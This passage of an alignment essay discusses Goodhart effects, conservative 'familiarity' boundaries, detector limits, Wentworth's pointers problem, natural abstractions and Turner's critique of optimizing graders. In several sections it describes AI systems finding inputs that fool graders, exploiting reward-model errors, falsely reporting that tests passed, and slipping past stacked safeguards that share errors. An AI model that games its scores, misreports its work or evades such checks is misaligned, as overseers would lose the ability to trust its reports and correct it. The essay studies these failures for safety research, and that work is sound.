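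Neither of his two remedies fully answers the objection. Flagging unusual steps for the user misses the worst cases, because the system classifies a loophole as ordinary and so does not flag it. The other remedy is to treat a case as an exception if it is the only one with the property being searched for. If 10,000 burrito designs pass and one costs a tenth as much as any other, a system looking for the cheapest design would refuse it.

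But every search ranks some option first, much as Yudkowsky warned that every planned event is special. Once the system refuses the cheapest design, the next cheapest becomes the cheapest one left, and a strict version of the rule refuses that one too.

Some tolerance would stop the regress. For example, the system could pick at random from the cheapest 5% of passing designs. If 1 in 10,000 passing designs is bad, the chance of picking a bad one is at most 0.2%, whereas always picking the cheapest could produce a bad one every time. This is close to Yudkowsky's hope that a system could stay near the center of what people have approved, but picking at random makes the search weaker.

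Methods based on uncertainty face the same objection. The *AISC team report*, from a project on milder forms of optimization, points out that maximizing expected utility is always best if the system's beliefs about the true utility are well calibrated. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, halving every score lowers the winner's from 4.6 to 2.3, which matches its average quality. But suppose ten of the answers have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the system assumes a standard deviation of 1 for every answer. The winner's corrected score is then about 7.7, while its quality averages about 0.2. The project found that a wrong prior can greatly affect the result. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully solves even the problem of selecting for ordinary noise.

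### Why familiarity may be easier to define

The last step of the objection is the weakest, because two definitions can both need to be free of loopholes without being equally hard to write. A definition of "good" has to classify every case correctly, but a definition of "familiar" can exclude as many good cases as developers can tolerate losing. The tightest-fit rule shows that such a definition can exist, because it never accepts a bad case when its assumptions hold. Developers can also train a detector without human judgments, as Yu and colleagues did.

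But learned detectors don't come with the features and concepts that the tightest fit's guarantee assumes. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification. The result concerns a system that can refuse to label an image. It labels an image x correctly, and if someone changes x by up to ε, it either gives the same label or refuses.

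Such a system can be turned into a classifier that never refuses. If someone changes an image x by up to ε/2 to produce x′, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the original system accepts, and uses its label. There is always at least one, x itself. Any other accepted image in the search is within ε of x, so it has the same label.

The search requires too much computation to be practical, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. So if a detector is as robust as claimed, a robust classifier can be learned from the same data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time, which is a reason to doubt the claims.

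The theorem covers only small changes to familiar cases, so gibberish may still be easy to refuse. The remaining loopholes are bad cases that closely resemble good ones. If the theorem is a guide to these, refusing them takes about as much data as judging them correctly, though it may take less computation.

Even an imperfect barrier can help alongside other safeguards, and Yudkowsky proposed conservatism as one component among several. If three independent safeguards each pass 1% of bad cases, only one bad case in a million passes all three, and the search needs about 13.8 extra nats. But safeguards can share errors, as the members of an ensemble do. If half the bad cases that pass one safeguard pass all three, the search needs only 5.3 extra nats, compared with 4.6 for a single safeguard.

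### A bad outcome that matches in every feature

Suppose a system describes burritos by their ingredients, weight, temperature and levels of 50 known toxins. While looking for the cheapest burrito, it finds a cooking oil with a contaminant that isn't on the list. A burrito made with this oil is in the middle of the known good ones on every feature. A distance detector finds nothing unusual, the members of an ensemble that uses these features agree, and the tightest fit around the good examples includes it. Judging whether the burrito is similar to the good ones is no easier than judging whether it is good, because the system lacks the information for either.

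Conservative planning may still help, because a burrito made in the usual way with ingredients from the usual shop tends to share the hidden properties of earlier burritos, including the absence of contaminants nobody thought of. This works only if the system compares suppliers and recipes as well as the burritos themselves. Even then, a search could find a supplier that matches the usual one in every recorded respect but differs in others.

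Limiting the search also helps, regardless of the features. Under best-of-n, the chance that the winner has a given property is at most n times the chance that a single draw has it. If a language model falsely reports that its tests passed in 1 answer out of 1,000, best-of-16 can raise that rate to at most 1.6%. At n = 1,000, the bound reaches 100% and offers no protection.

### Values that depend on things nobody observes

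A system may also have every feature it needs and draw the boundary around the wrong one. Wentworth (2020) explains in *The Pointers Problem* why this is hard to avoid. He models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses actions to maximize expected utility. Most of the variables in that model, such as trees, atoms and the happiness of strangers, are latent, meaning the person infers them without observing them directly. The person's utility depends on the actual values of these variables, since people want strangers to be happy and not merely to seem so.

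The pointers problem is to find what these variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another system's model. "Tree" probably corresponds to something, because the pattern recurs all over Earth and examining one tree gives information about others. "Ghost" probably doesn't, so a system can't act on a person's wish for ghosts to be happy. If the system adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes, but a better model may have no variable for what the person values.

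In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures from possible worlds and learns from how the person ranks them. The person ranks worlds low if their pictures show mass graves, which mostly appear in news reports, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

A conservative boundary would solve part of this problem. Suppose that none of 1,000 approved worlds contained mass killings or news of them. If the system's model has a variable for each, the tightest fit limits both to zero, and nobody has to specify which one people meant to rule out. But if the model tracks only the news, the boundary limits only the news, not the killings. And if ten of the approved worlds contained killings that the person approving them missed, the tightest fit must allow killings.

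Better labels won't always be available, even after the outcome. In a later note on the post, Wentworth imagines paying to have names etched on a plaque on a spacecraft that leaves the solar system. If someone left the names off, the people who paid might never find out. Developers have no measure of true reward to test against for outcomes like this.

A review published with *The Pointers Problem* called the question important but not very new, comparing it to De Blanc's "ontological crises", in which an agent changes its model of the world. The review also objected that people learn, so they don't have one fixed model. It suggested defining the reward on a loose model that leaves many details open, and requiring all more detailed hypotheses to map onto it. The reward would then keep its meaning as the system learned more, as long as the loose model was compatible with the real world.

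### Whether a system's concepts would match human ones

The pointers problem is easier if a system's model already contains something close to the human concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many human concepts describe patterns that very different minds would also learn to use. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects this hypothesis, and that this rejection explains most of their disagreement about AI. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts would not be built from human concepts and would be "utterly alien".

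If Yudkowsky is right that an AI system's concepts would differ greatly from ours, Wentworth argues, a faithful translation of "human" into the system's terms might be extremely long, so training would have to be very precise to instill it. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever matched its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that used fewer resources. It also couldn't reliably follow instructions, because the words would mean something different to it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right instead, most human concepts have fairly short translations, which developers could use. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right at about 10–20%.

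Yudkowsky's reply was less absolute. He expected an AI to share some concepts with humans for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but fewer about actions and what they make possible. He expected the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that experiences nothing like effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". He considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

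Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" the way people do, but he thought the first important uses of strong AI would be in science and engineering, which need few such concepts. He also suspected that corrigibility might not be reflective after all. Another participant argued that a system that predicts people well will probably represent their values, because people act on those values, but a system can represent someone's values without acting on them.

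Yudkowsky thought more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give a system any chosen goal, even if the concept is available. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

How much the dispute matters for conservative concepts depends on the task. On Yudkowsky's view, a system is more likely to share our concept of "screwdriver" than our concept of "helpful answer", which depends on what people find clear or appealing. But how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it, so a system with alien concepts could still draw a different boundary around the same 10,000 screwdrivers.

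### Designs that don't search for the highest grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the demand behind the circularity objection. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) argues against any plan to build a grader that stays accurate under a strong search and then make an AI care only about its grades. If the plan works, the AI will look for inputs that fool the grader, because those get the highest grades. Turner is 95% confident that such inputs will exist. Developers haven't found a safe grader even for the task of duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else, which suggests to him that the obstacle is this kind of grading rather than the complexity of human values.

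Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard with a child who values working hard. As the first child becomes smarter, he finds plans that get high marks without any work. The second child can also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool him. If he can predict where a line of thought would lead, he will avoid thoughts that would make him work less.

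How much this helps depends on how many options a system considers. In Turner's example, a raffle winner can choose either a book worth 10 or a widget worth 1. Estimates of value have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. The winner picks a widget about 4% of the time when there are three to choose from, and more than 99% of the time when there are 1,000. Turner's proposed agent would generate a few sensible plans and choose among them, so it would face a much milder form of the problem.

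On this view, a reward model is a tool for shaping a network during training. Turner compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. The reward model would have to give suitable rewards for outputs that occur in training, but not for every output a superhuman search could find.

Critics replied that the same problem arises when developers try to instill the value. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward a system for producing them, the system may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" can still value candy, whereas a search for the highest-graded plan can fail because of one badly overrated plan. But the critics' examples involve systems that learn the wrong value rather than an incomplete version of the right one, such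 as a system that values pretty, transparent rocks and might fill the universe with quartz.

Another reply was that Turner's argument applies mainly to simple graders that never change. A better grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and refuse plans that make the AI more capable without also improving the grader. It would only have to withstand the AI it was grading. Turner expects this to fail, and is about 90% confident of that even when the grader is reasonably smarter than the AI.

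Even if Turner's argument holds for future agents, current methods still need robust scores. Best-of-n by definition picks the output with the highest score, even when that score is wrong. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scored well, so it can also find the reward model's errors when the policy has no goal of fooling anyone. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, training on a process reward model produced a policy that gave the same empty answer to every problem. A reward model used only to shape the policy therefore still has to be right about the outputs that training leads to.

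### Observations that would help settle the disagreements

If familiar answers are easier to define than good ones, a detector of unfamiliar answers should withstand a stronger attack than a reward model trained with similar data and compute. Developers could test this by training one attacker against each and comparing how much search each attacker needs to get a bad answer through. A detector that reuses the reward model's features is more likely to share its errors, so the comparison should include a detector with separately learned features.

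To test whether AI systems share human concepts, researchers could train systems on different data and with different sensors, then use ordinary cases to fit a simple translation between each system's internal variables and a human concept. They should test the translation on strange cases. Wentworth's view predicts that it will usually still work, while Yudkowsky's predicts that it will work better for "electron" than for "easy to understand". Researchers should also check how the results change with capability, because the pessimistic view, as Wentworth describes it, is that a system's concepts become more alien as it becomes more powerful.

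To test Turner's claim, researchers could leave a known flaw in the training score and check that the system never exploits it during training. They would then describe the flaw to the trained system and give it a task in which exploiting the flaw would raise the score but spoil the result. If Turner is right, a system that has learned to value the result will leave the flaw alone, even as it becomes more capable. If more capable systems exploited the flaw more often, that would suggest training had taught them to pursue the score.
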